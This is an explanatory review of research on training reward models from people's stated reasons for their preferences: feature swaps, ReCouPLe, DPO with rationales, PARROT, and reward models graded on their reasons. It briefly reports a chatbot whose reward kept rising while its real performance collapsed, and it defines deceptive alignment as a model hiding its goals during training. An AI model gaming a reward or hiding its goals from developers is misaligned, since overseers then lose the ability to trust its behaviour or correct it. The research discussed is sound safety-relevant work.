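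This assumes that people have preferences about features. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about the size, colour or bounciness of balls in general.

### Swapping the features nobody mentions

Peng and colleagues also use what people leave out of their explanations. If a forager says that colour and smell decided the choice between two mushrooms, a listener would assume that weight didn't matter, so the forager should make the same choice if the mushrooms swapped weights. The program can therefore swap the weights and keep the forager's choice as the label, whereas the workers who edited film reviews had to write each change by hand.

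In one example, each mushroom has two features. A person prefers ⟨0, 1⟩ to ⟨10, 2⟩ and says that the first feature, perhaps the amount of poison, was the important one. The program swaps the two mushrooms' values for the second feature and adds a comparison in which ⟨0, 2⟩ is preferred to ⟨10, 1⟩.

If the reward is w₁ times the first feature plus w₂ times the second, the preferred mushroom is ahead by −10w₁ − w₂ in the original pair and by −10w₁ + w₂ in the new one. The table shows three reward models that fit the original pair equally well:

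| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Original pair: probability of the recorded choice | Swapped pair: probability of the recorded choice | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| −0.1, −1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 0, −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 2.25 |

w₂ changes the lead by equal and opposite amounts in the two pairs. Because the penalty rises faster as a lead shrinks than it falls as a lead grows, the total penalty for any given w₁ is lowest when w₂ is 0. The swap therefore pushes w₂, the weight of the unmentioned feature, towards zero.

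If only one of six features matters, the program can turn a single comparison into up to 31 new ones by swapping any combination of the other five. It swaps only the values that appear in the pair. Peng and colleagues chose this over trying every possible value because a feature that didn't matter in one choice may matter in another.

The method was tested on simulated foragers who always answered correctly, using reward functions in which one, three or all six features mattered. Feature comparisons and swaps each helped the reward model learn from fewer examples, and using both worked best. The advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered, which makes sense because the program then had the most features to swap.

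### The mushroom study

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online and divided them into three groups of 12. One group only chose between mushrooms, another also compared the features, and the third did both and described the important features in words. Each person answered 30 questions. The third group's answers produced the most accurate reward models, especially when few features mattered.

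The extra questions did not always seem to require more effort. Compared with people who only chose between mushrooms, those who also compared features found it harder to describe their preferences, were more frustrated and took longer. Those who compared features and wrote descriptions showed no significant increase over the choice-only group on any of these measures, which is strange because they had the most to do. Each group had only 12 people, so this is weak evidence that descriptions are easy to provide.

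The researchers gave participants reward functions, taught them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, and asked them to answer accordingly rather than by their own tastes. The study shows that people can report a reason they have been given, but not whether they know why they prefer one thing to another.

### When people leave out something that matters

The swaps depend on people mentioning everything that affected their choice, but they often don't. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes an experiment in which people asked for flights in their own words. They tended to mention only the features with the most extreme weights. In one case, arrival time helped make a flight the best option, but the person asking didn't mention it.

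Suppose a traveller gives a weight of 1 to a low price and 0.5 to an early arrival. Flight A is cheaper than flight B by 1 unit and earlier by 3 units, so it leads by 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The traveller chooses A and says "I like cheap flights", because price has the larger weight. If the program then swaps the arrival times, A is behind by 0.5, but the program still records A as preferred in the new comparison.

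The swap can do harm even when the new label is correct. If A were cheaper by 3 units and earlier by 2, it would be ahead by 4 before the swap and by 2 after it. The traveller would choose A both times, but the two comparisons together would still push the weight on arrival time towards zero.

Peng and colleagues tested their method on descriptions from this flight experiment, using GPT-4 to identify which of eight features each one mentioned. Despite the omissions, feature comparisons and swaps together produced more accurate rewards than choices alone across 20 reward functions. The feature comparisons may have made up for some of the omissions.

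Other methods assume less when a person doesn't mention a feature. The model in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* learns from both the words of a request and the flight it refers to, and it did better than versions that used only one. The choice of flight can reveal a preference about arrival time that the request doesn't mention. The model in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) lowers the weights of unmentioned features a little after each comment.

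A program can also ask directly which features are irrelevant. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the program asks a language model several times and uses the majority answer. If seven out of ten answers are that a feature is irrelevant, the program applies that judgment at 70% strength. But the language model is given only a description of the task, so it may label a feature irrelevant even though a particular person cares about it.

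### Splitting a recording along the reason

All of these methods need a list of features. Hwang and colleagues, who described the toy-box problem, present ReCouPLe, which uses the wording of the reason instead. A neural network turns each recording of a robot into a vector φ. A language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a vector ψ. The reward is the dot product φ·θ. Training changes only the network that produces φ.

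ReCouPLe projects φ onto the reason, which splits it into a part that points along ψ and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. If Δ means the chosen recording's value minus the rejected one's, the training loss has three terms:

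- The reason loss, −ln σ(Δr∥), requires the part along the reason to explain the choice by itself.
- The consistency loss keeps the other part from explaining it. The equality variant uses (Δr⊥)², which is lowest when r⊥ is the same for both recordings. The inequality variant uses −ln σ(Δr∥ − Δr⊥), which only asks the reason to explain more of the choice than everything else does, and adds the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty on the total reward.
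- The ratio limit penalises the network if r∥ makes up more than a set fraction of the reward, so that the network doesn't put everything into that part.

Suppose ψ is (1, 0) and θ is (1, 1). Here are two ways the network could represent the same pair of recordings:

| Vectors for the chosen and rejected recordings | Total rewards | Ordinary penalty | Reason loss | Equality penalty | Inequality penalty |
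|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) and (0, 3) | 5 and 3 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 4 | 2.25 |
| (2, 3) and (0, 3) | 5 and 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training has no reason to favour either. ReCouPLe favours the second, where the whole difference lies along the reason.

### The colour-swapped test

Hwang and colleagues trained reward models for a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the placing and pushing tasks. The test swapped the colours. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the right recording, averaged over three runs:

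| Training method | Picking (trained on two tasks) | Placing (trained on two tasks) | Picking (trained on four tasks) | Pulling (trained on four tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately, no reasons | 54% | 83% | 54% | 87% |
| Tasks together, no reasons | 60% | 82% | 71% | 91% |
| Peng and colleagues' method, adapted | 62% | 80% | 70% | 91% |
| ReCouPLe, equality variant | 82% | 94% | 77% | 86% |
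| ReCouPLe, inequality variant | 63% | 81% | 60% | 87% |

The equality variant did best on picking and placing, but it did worse on pulling than training on the same tasks without reasons did. Its lead on picking shrank from 22 points to about 7 when the researchers trained on four tasks instead of two. The inequality variant was little or no better than training without reasons.

ReCouPLe's advantage was larger when the reward models learned from camera images, where colour is a stronger distraction. After training on all four tasks, the equality variant reached at least 96% accuracy on each, while the model trained without reasons reached 53% on picking and 59% on pulling.

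Most of the benefit came from the consistency loss. Without it, average accuracy on the two-task tests fell from 87% to 73%, and removing the ratio limit as well made no further difference. Training had to both encourage the model to use the reason and stop it from using anything else, much as gradient penalties stop a network from using marked pixels.

Accuracy on picking was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons attached, compared with 82% when all of them did. However, every reason in the main version of this test was the same sentence, "the cube is larger", so someone could have written it once and applied it to all 1,000 comparisons for each task. In a separate test, using 16 different phrasings per task raised accuracy on picking to 87%.

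It isn't clear how much the meaning of the stated reason mattered. In a single task, the network could satisfy every term in the loss by representing colour along ψ, since colour and size always go together. Size is favoured over colour when two tasks with opposite colours share the same reason, because size is then the simplest feature that explains both sets of choices. A meaningless sentence might work just as well if it accompanied every comparison. Testing ReCouPLe with such a sentence, or with a false one such as "the cube is red", would settle the question, as tests with random regions did for visual question answering.

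Another experiment is more convincing because it used several different reasons. The robot had to push a puck, either directly or past a wall, and in training the background colour revealed which recording was preferred. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the model that had been trained on both tasks together without reasons was 37% accurate on direct pushing and 23% on pushing past the wall. The inequality variant scored 79% and 90%, and the equality variant 71% and 76%. Hwang and colleagues expect the inequality variant to work better when people have many different reasons, but a developer may not know in advance whether they will.

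Reasons also helped with a task that was not in the training data, picking up a puck and placing it on a goal. Accuracy was 55% without reasons and 66% with the equality variant. On one of the three training tasks, however, accuracy fell from 89% to 84%.

Robots trained on more accurate reward models generally did better. Across the puck tasks, a reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar data correlated strongly with the robot's success (0.92). But a correct reward may not be enough. Chen and colleagues mention CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent rewarded for getting the coin can learn just to run right, and a better explanation of the reward would not prevent that.

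### Reasons generated from the true reward

A program, not a person, generated all the reasons in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. In the cube tasks, it attached a sentence that was true by design. In the puck tasks, it calculated how much each component of the true reward had contributed to the choice, then randomly picked one to give as the reason, favouring larger contributions. If three components contributed 2, 1 and 0, it would name them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

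The simulated people therefore made occasional mistakes, but their reasons still depended on what had determined the choice. The formula is nearly the same as the one Basu and colleagues used to model people's answers. Real people may instead confabulate or give whichever reason is easiest to put into words.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect. Among the experiments with robots, mushrooms, flights and driving, only the driving study asked people to explain their own preferences, and its ten participants chose reasons from a menu. A false reason could be worse than none. If someone wanted the larger box but said they chose it because it was red, ReCouPLe would push the reward model towards colour and penalise it for using size.

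## Does training on reasons for preferences improve language models?

A language model can learn a reason as it learns any other text, by predicting the words, whereas a robot's reward model needs extra components to connect a reason such as "the cube is larger" to a video. Experiments have found large gains from training language models on reasons, but they used reasons that language models wrote. In a direct comparison using reasons that people wrote, a reward model did slightly better without them.

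### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on preference comparisons without first fitting a reward model. It keeps a fixed copy of the model, called the reference. An answer's reward is how much more probable the model in training makes it than the reference does, on a logarithmic scale. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry penalty gives the loss:

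$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. The model in training assigns an answer the probability π_θ, and the reference model assigns it π_ref. The number β scales the reward for a change in probability from π_ref to π_θ.

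Before training, the two models are identical, so both rewards are 0 and the penalty is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, both answers are 100 words long, and training makes each word of the preferred answer about 10% more probable and each word of the rejected one about 10% less probable. The logarithms are then about 10 and −10, the rewards are about 1 and −1, and the penalty falls to about 0.13.

### Predicting the reason as well

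Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added reasons to this loss. They start from the probability of seeing both the preference and the reason r, and split it into two factors:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l,\, r \mid x) = p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\; p(r \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

The first factor is the one DPO already uses. The second is the probability that the language model, told which answer won, would give this reason for it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a weight γ controls how much the reason counts:

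$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \ln \pi_\theta(r \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

The weight γ matters because each word of a reason adds to the penalty. If the model gives each word of a 50-word reason a probability of 0.3, the reason's penalty is about 60, while the DPO penalty starts at 0.69. A γ of 0.01 would make the two about equal.

This makes the reason an extra training target, as in the e-SNLI experiments. After training, the model answers prompts as usual, and nobody has to supply a reason.

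### Better answers from fewer comparisons

Just and colleagues used as many as 12,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, Orca DPO Pairs and UltraFeedback. In the main experiments, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on reasons the model itself had written. GPT-4o then compared answers to 512 test prompts from each dataset.

On the Orca dataset, the model trained with ordinary DPO beat the model it started from about 60% of the time after 9,000 comparisons. The model trained with reasons reached that win rate after 3,000 comparisons and later exceeded 66%. This result is the basis for the claim that reasons can reduce the data needed by up to a factor of three. When GPT-4o compared the two methods directly, the model trained with reasons won more than 60% of the time on both datasets. Training with reasons takes fewer comparisons, but each one takes longer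 to train on because it contains more text.

The answers also became shorter, and slightly more of them were correct on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions:

| Training data and method | Average answer length (characters) | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Orca, DPO | 2,021 | 34.9% |
| Orca, DPO with reasons | 364 | 35.7% |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 2,066 | 31.5% |
| UltraFeedback, DPO with reasons | 1,299 | 33.1% |

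Ordinary DPO produced answers more than twice as long as the preferred Orca answers it was meant to imitate, which averaged 784 characters. Training on reasons produced much shorter answers that still won, so a judge's bias towards long answers can't explain the wins. Just and colleagues observe that answers get much shorter when the reasons mention conciseness. The model may also have picked up its answer length from the reasons it was learning to write, which a length-matched control would test. The gains on TriviaQA are only 0.8 and 1.6 points, which is weak support for the claim that reasons reduce false statements.

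The comparison on UltraFeedback may overstate the benefit of training on reasons. Ordinary DPO got worse there as the training data grew, possibly because of overfitting, but the direct comparison used the DPO model trained on 12,000 preference pairs. Training the model to predict any sensible text, not just reasons, might have limited the overfitting. Replacing the reasons with an equal amount of ordinary text, such as the preferred answers, would test this.

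Reasons also helped with ORPO, another training method, which doesn't use a reference model. The version with reasons won 55% of comparisons and lost 43%.

### Shuffled and reversed reasons

Just and colleagues ran a control in which they shuffled the reasons, pairing each preference comparison with the reason for a different one. The model trained on the shuffled reasons won less than 1% of head-to-head comparisons with the model trained on the original reasons. When they reversed the meaning of the reasons instead, the model won 10% and lost 87%.

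These results show that bad reasons do harm, but not how much good ones help. If shuffled reasons were just useless, the model trained on them should have performed about as well as ordinary DPO and won roughly 40% of the time. Instead it lost almost every comparison, which suggests that the shuffled reasons damaged it, perhaps by teaching it to write text unrelated to the prompt. Neither altered version was compared with ordinary DPO.

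Models learned faster from general reasons, such as that an answer was clear and direct, than from detailed ones that referred to particular parts of the answers. Just and colleagues suggest this is because general reasons name features that recur across many comparisons, so the model can reuse what it learns. Reasons written by Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-Mini worked too, although a model gained slightly more from reasons it had written itself.

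That last result makes it unlikely that the reasons added much outside knowledge. Mistral was told which answer won, explained the choice using its existing knowledge, and was then trained on that explanation. Like the cup program of the 1980s, it may have learned to use that knowledge more efficiently.

### Three regimes of informativeness

Just and colleagues also offer a theory of when reasons should help. They reduce each reason to a single fact, which of the two answers it supports, and ask how much this reveals about the preference beyond what the prompt and the answers reveal. They distinguish three regimes:

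- An uninformative reason supports the preferred answer half the time and the other one half the time. It adds nothing.
- A maximally informative reason always supports the preferred answer. It removes all the remaining uncertainty about the choice.
- A moderately informative reason supports the preferred answer more than half the time but not always. Its value rises with its accuracy.

If the two answers look equally likely to be preferred, a reason that always identifies the preferred one provides 1 bit of information about the preference, and one that is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits. If the answers alone make one choice 90% likely, the same reasons provide only 0.47 and 0.10 bits.

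This is a poor measure of what a stated reason adds. A reason written to justify a known label will nearly always support the preferred answer, so it counts as maximally informative even if it is only "the first answer is better", which the learner already has from the label. In the toy-box example, "because it is larger" was useful because it ruled out colour, and the theory leaves this out. The theory also describes a model that predicts the preference from the reason, whereas the training method has the model predict the reason from the preference.

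### Reasons written by people

Some of these comparisons never involved a human choice. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4's ratings determine which answer counts as preferred (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). So for that dataset, language models chose the preferred answers, wrote the reasons and judged the results.

Researchers at NVIDIA released HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of people's choices between answers and their reasons for them. Three to five annotators saw each prompt with two answers. They rated each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose the better one, indicated how much better it was, and explained why in writing. One sample explanation in the guidelines was that a list used capital letters as item markers when the prompt had asked for lower case, and got the facts about respiration wrong.

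The explanations averaged about four sentences. The researchers separated the statement of which answer was better from the rest of each explanation and discarded the 7.6% of explanations that lacked such a statement. They also removed comparisons on which annotators disagreed too much, judging disagreement by the preference scores rather than the reasons. That left 7,118 comparisons.

A language model classified 78% of the explanations as discussing helpfulness, 61% as discussing correctness, and only 6% as mentioning style, such as friendliness or humour. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators focused on substance. But the annotators' guidelines put following instructions and correctness first, so the explanations may partly reflect what annotators thought they should say.

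The researchers used the reasons to make the dataset easier to interpret and in one set of training experiments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct learned to read both answers, write an explanation and then name the better answer. Other versions learned to write only the statement of preference, about half of which contained the word "because", or only which answer had won. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench:

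| What the model learned to produce | Overall | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, then verdict | 88.1% | 94.4% | 82.2% | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| Statement of preference only | 88.4% | 96.4% | 78.7% | 93.4% | 85.3% |
| Verdict only | 90.0% | 96.1% | 80.0% | 93.1% | 90.9% |
| A score for each answer (Bradley-Terry) | 91.5% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% |

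Leaving out the explanations raised overall accuracy by 1.9 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns why one answer is better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations. The wording of the explanations may also have dominated the training loss, as it did for e-SNLI, since each explanation had around 100 words and the verdict only a few.

Explanations did help on difficult chat, where both answers are good but one is better, as in most of the annotators' comparisons. Accuracy there was 2.2 points higher with explanations than with verdicts alone, but on reasoning, which covers maths and code, it was 6 points lower. Using up to three people's explanations for each comparison instead of one raised the difficult-chat score from 71.7% to 82.2%. These differences should be treated with caution because the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which saved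 version of each model to report. They warn that a larger dataset, or one with more structured explanations, could give a different result.

The strength of a preference was more useful than the reason for it. Multiplying each comparison's penalty by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much better the preferred answer was, raised the Bradley-Terry model's score from 91.5% to 92.7%. The best reward model, which scored 94.1%, used these strengths and the helpfulness ratings but none of the explanations.

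The human edits in the later HelpSteer3 dataset serve a different purpose, and they don't show whether reasons make a reward model more accurate.

### Inferring the reason from the choice

A generative reward model writes out its reasons before it gives a verdict, as Llama did in the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents PARROT, a method for training such a model from people's choices alone, without a large collection of written reasons. The team applied it to people's choices between two images made from the same request.

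PARROT treats the reason z as a hidden variable, something that would explain the choice y but that nobody recorded. Training raises a lower limit on the log probability of the choice:

$$\ln P_\theta(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\ln P_\theta(y \mid x, z)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,P_\theta(z \mid x)\right)$$

Here x is the request with its two images, and q is a teacher model that proposes reasons after seeing the choice. The first term is high when the reason makes the choice predictable. The second is a penalty that grows as the teacher's reasons move further from those the student model would write without seeing the choice.

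Suppose someone preferred image A, and the teacher always explains that the sign in image B is misspelt. Given that reason, the student assigns the choice a probability of 0.9, but it comes up with that reason only half the time. The limit is ln 0.9 + ln 0.5, or −0.80. If the student learns to spot the misspelling 90% of the time, the limit rises to −0.21.

PARROT has three steps. The teacher model, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives the two images and the person's choice and writes a justification covering qualities such as faithfulness to the request. It then receives its justification without the choice and predicts which image the person preferred. PARROT keeps only the justifications that lead to a correct prediction, about 72% of them. Finally, a student model with 8 billion parameters learns to generate these justifications and the verdicts without receiving the choice.

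The filter removes justifications that contradict the choice or contain too little information to predict it. It can't detect whether a justification gives the person's actual reason. Someone may have chosen image A for its colours and never read the sign, but a justification that cites the misspelling would still predict that choice and pass the filter.

Wang and colleagues trained the student on 80,000 comparisons. The table shows how often different models agreed with the recorded preferences on three benchmarks, two of which test new images and edits to existing images separately:

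| Model | MMRB2, new images | MMRB2, edits | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, new images | GenAI-Bench, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 59.4% | 61.7% | 51.9% | 55.1% | 50.1% |
| Student trained on the teacher's output, without PARROT | 57.4% | 65.6% | 56.8% | 59.3% | 62.8% |
| Teacher | 64.1% | 67.3% | 64.2% | 66.9% | 76.3% |
| Student trained with PARROT | 64.2% | 70.3% | 66.2% | 69.8% | 80.1% |

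The student matched or beat a teacher four times its size. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way PARROT constructs reasons, because a student that only copied the teacher did much worse. But the student that copied the teacher also got no information about people's choices, since its teacher had not seen them. A fairer control would train the student on the same 80,000 choices without reasons. HelpSteer2-Preference used this kind of control.

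The closest thing to that control is EditReward-7B, which outputs only a score. A PARROT model of about the same size, trained on far less preference data, outscored it on all three image-editing tests, by 1.3, 6.6 and 10 points. The two models also differed in other ways, so the written reasons may account for only part of the gap.

The PARROT model also worked better for training image generators. FLUX.1-dev scored 61.0 on a benchmark of how well images match requests. Its score rose to 70.3 after training with the PARROT model and to 66.5 with the untrained teacher, but fell to 60.1 with MultiReward, which gives only scores.

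Unlike a score, a written critique can also be used to correct a request. When an image gets a low score, the PARROT model can rewrite the request based on its critique, and the generator tries again. On a test of physically realistic editing, this raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score from 41.1 to 48.1, compared with 45.3 for rewriting requests without looking at the images and 44.3 for further training with the PARROT model's scores.

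### Testing human reasons against machine-written ones

The gains so far have come from training on machine-written reasons. They show that a model can learn more from a preference when it also trains on a plausible explanation of it, but they don't show that an explanation from the person who made the choice adds useful information. In HelpSteer2-Preference, training on human-written reasons slightly reduced overall performance, though it may have improved performance on the kind of comparison the annotators had explained.

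The two sets of results are hard to compare because Just and colleagues added reasons as an extra training target, while the HelpSteer2-Preference model had to write its reasons before each verdict. A direct test would keep the training method and the human choices the same and change only the explanations. It would compare no explanation, the person's own reason, a reason from someone else who made the same choice, and a reason from a language model that had been told the choice. The reasons would all be of similar length.

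If a person's own reasons worked better for predicting that person's later choices than reasons written by a stranger or a model, they would contain information that the stranger and the model could not guess. If all three kinds of reason worked equally well, developers could use the model-written ones, which are much cheaper. HelpSteer2-Preference already includes several people's reasons for most comparisons, so much of the data needed to test this exists.

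## Should a reward model be graded on its reasons as well as its verdict?

Developers usually train a generative reward model only on whether its verdict is right, not on the reasons it writes first. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the model will often be right by luck. Suppose it finds a sound reason in 60% of comparisons and guesses on the rest. It gets 80% of its verdicts right, and a quarter of those are lucky guesses. On maths problems with 1,000 possible answers, guessing would add almost nothing to its score.

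A superficial cue can also lead to the right verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone writes that their presentation went terribly. One answer offers sympathy and a bulleted list of advice, and the other explains the role of the amygdala in anxiety. The reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but its reason is that bullet points are easy to scan. A chatbot trained with that reward model could learn to write more bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

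### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The researchers used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose between two answers and explained their choices, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each model's reasons with the human ones. The reasons were wrong for 26% of the right verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a model trained to judge answers. On a set of maths problems, right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

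When a model gave the wrong verdict, it almost never gave the right reasons. This is partly true by definition, because a person's reason for preferring answer A can hardly match a model's reason for preferring answer B.

The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Lai and colleagues found that only 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 were based on wrong reasons. They had Gemini 3 Pro merge several people's reasons into one reference explanation, then judge whether each model had identified the decisive points. Gemini 3 Pro's own rate was the lowest, at 6%, but it had written the references and judged the answers.

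They also showed why wrong reasons may matter. Two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, got about 74% and 75% of HelpSteer3 verdicts right, but they gave wrong reasons for 40% and 59% of those correct verdicts. The researchers then used each model to train the same chatbot. The chatbot kept improving on independent tests when trained with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its test performance collapsed even as its reward kept rising.

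Across the reward models tested, the chatbot's later performance correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with how often the reward model got both the verdict and the reason right, and at 0.22 to 0.38 with verdict accuracy alone. The comparison covers only a handful of closely related models, so the one collapse may account for much of the difference.

### Counting the human reasons a model finds

A yes/no judgment of whether a reward model's reasons match people's misses partial agreement. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, proposes a finer measure called rationale consistency. GPT-5 splits people's explanations into separate points, dropping vague remarks and duplicates. The reward model lists its five most important reasons. Another language model then matches the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one human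 point, so a broad reason can't get credit for several.

The procedure, MetaJudge, picks the set of matches with the highest total score. Rationale consistency is that total divided by the number of human points, averaged over all comparisons:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

Here S is the total match score for comparison k, H is the number of human points, and N is the number of comparisons. This is a form of recall, the share of the human points that the model found.

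In one comparison, a user asked for ads for a product called Tips, with the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress and a "count limit" of 100. People preferred answer B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3. Their reasons were very different:

| Human point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
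| A's ads are longer than 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |
| Score | 0/4 = 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

o3-mini gave B credit for a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, but it didn't check the length of A's ads. It also praised B's emojis and clear labels. The score for o3 is arguably too low, because plenty of ads use hashtags.

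The last human point counts against B, the preferred answer. GPT-5 was told to keep only specific problems, so the list includes flaws in both answers but no praise. If someone preferred a story because it was moving, the list would leave that reason out.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models on 1,000 comparisons with an average of 4.4 human points each. The best, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored only about 0.4. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. The scores barely changed when a different language model did the matching. The models ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing comparisons that other people had annotated.

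A score of 0.4 is hard to judge without a human baseline. The human list combines points from several annotators, so a single annotator would probably not score 1 either. For example, two workers editing the same film review mostly changed different words.

Lai and colleagues' term for right verdicts with wrong reasons, "spurious correctness", fits better than the Qwen team's, "deceptive alignment". Deceptive alignment usually means that a model has goals of its own and behaves well in training so that its developers won't change it. Nothing in these experiments suggests that o3-mini had such goals or was trying to mislead anyone.

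### Two ways to reward reasons

Both Wang teams train reward models with a method that samples several judgments of the same comparison and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight sampled verdicts are right, verdict-only training gives them the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the comparison, even if only one of the eight came with a sound reason. Grading the reasons as well gives that judgment a higher reward than the others, so the model can learn from it.

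The Qwen team multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict:

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}, \qquad R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

The verdict score is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reasons score uses the order of the model's reasons. At each reason that matches a human point, it takes the share of the model's reasons so far that match, including that one. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human points, so a model scores higher if it puts its matching reasons first. If there are four human points and the model's first, second and fourth reasons match, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4, or 0.69. If the third, fourth and fifth match instead, it is (0.33 + 0.5 + 0.6)/4, or 0.36.

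The verdict score is necessary. When the team rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues instead add a bonus to the reward for a right verdict. In their method, RM-NLHF, a wrong verdict earns 0 and a right one earns

$$R = 1 + \lambda b$$

where b is 1 if the model's reasons are close enough to the human ones and 0 if they aren't, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Only core reasons count, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice on their own. The test is an F1 score above 0.5, which takes into account both how many human reasons the model found and how many of its own reasons matched. If a person gave two core reasons and the model gives one of them and nothing else, its F1 score is 0.67 and it earns the bonus. If it adds two reasons that don't match, the score falls to 0.4 and it doesn't.

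They chose F1 because rewarding recall alone had taught the model to write too many reasons. Even with F1, long training led it to repeat the same reason, so they changed the scoring instructions to give repetition a zero.

A right verdict whose reasons match nothing on the human list earns 0 under the product reward, the same as a wrong verdict, but still earns 1 under the bonus reward.

### Better verdicts and better chatbots

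Wang, Liu and colleagues compared their reward with verdict-only training, keeping everything else the same. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can recognise subtle differences without being swayed by style, and JudgeBench tests it on difficult knowledge and reasoning questions. They also used the 30-billion-parameter reward models to train chatbots, which they tested on Arena Hard v2:

| Test | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
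|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, 14-billion-parameter model | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| RM-Bench, 30-billion-parameter model | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench, 14-billion-parameter model | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| JudgeBench, 30-billion-parameter model | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Arena Hard v2, difficult prompts | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Arena Hard v2, creative writing | 62.0% | 69.1% |

The chatbot's gain in creative writing is well outside the margin of error, but the gain on difficult prompts isn't. The researchers suggest that creative requests often contain constraints, such as a word limit, that a reward model trained only on verdicts may not check.

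Verdict-only training also made the reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, it lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, whereas grading the reasons raised it to 0.37. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with verdict-only training and fell to almost zero when the reasons were graded too. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because grading the reasons trained the model on much the same measure. In creative writing, which was new to the model, grading the reasons raised consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25, so the main benefit was avoiding the drop to 0.17 that came with verdict-only training.

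Lai and colleagues found that training on verdicts alone increased the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons from 40% to 47% in a 14-billion-parameter model but hardly changed it in an 8-billion-parameter one. Their own method, which gives a reward only when both the verdict and the reasons are right, reduced the share in both models.

The gains from the bonus were smaller. With 7 billion parameters, RM-NLHF beat the same model without the bonus on all seven benchmarks, and its scores average 63.4%, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. The paper gives RM-NLHF's average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its own scores. In head-to-head comparisons on Arena Hard v2, a chatbot trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of the time and lost 39%, averaged over four language-model judges. The lead ranged from 23 points with one judge to less than 6 with two others. Its answers were shorter than its rival's,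 so a bias towards longer answers can't explain the wins.

### A scorer for missing reasons

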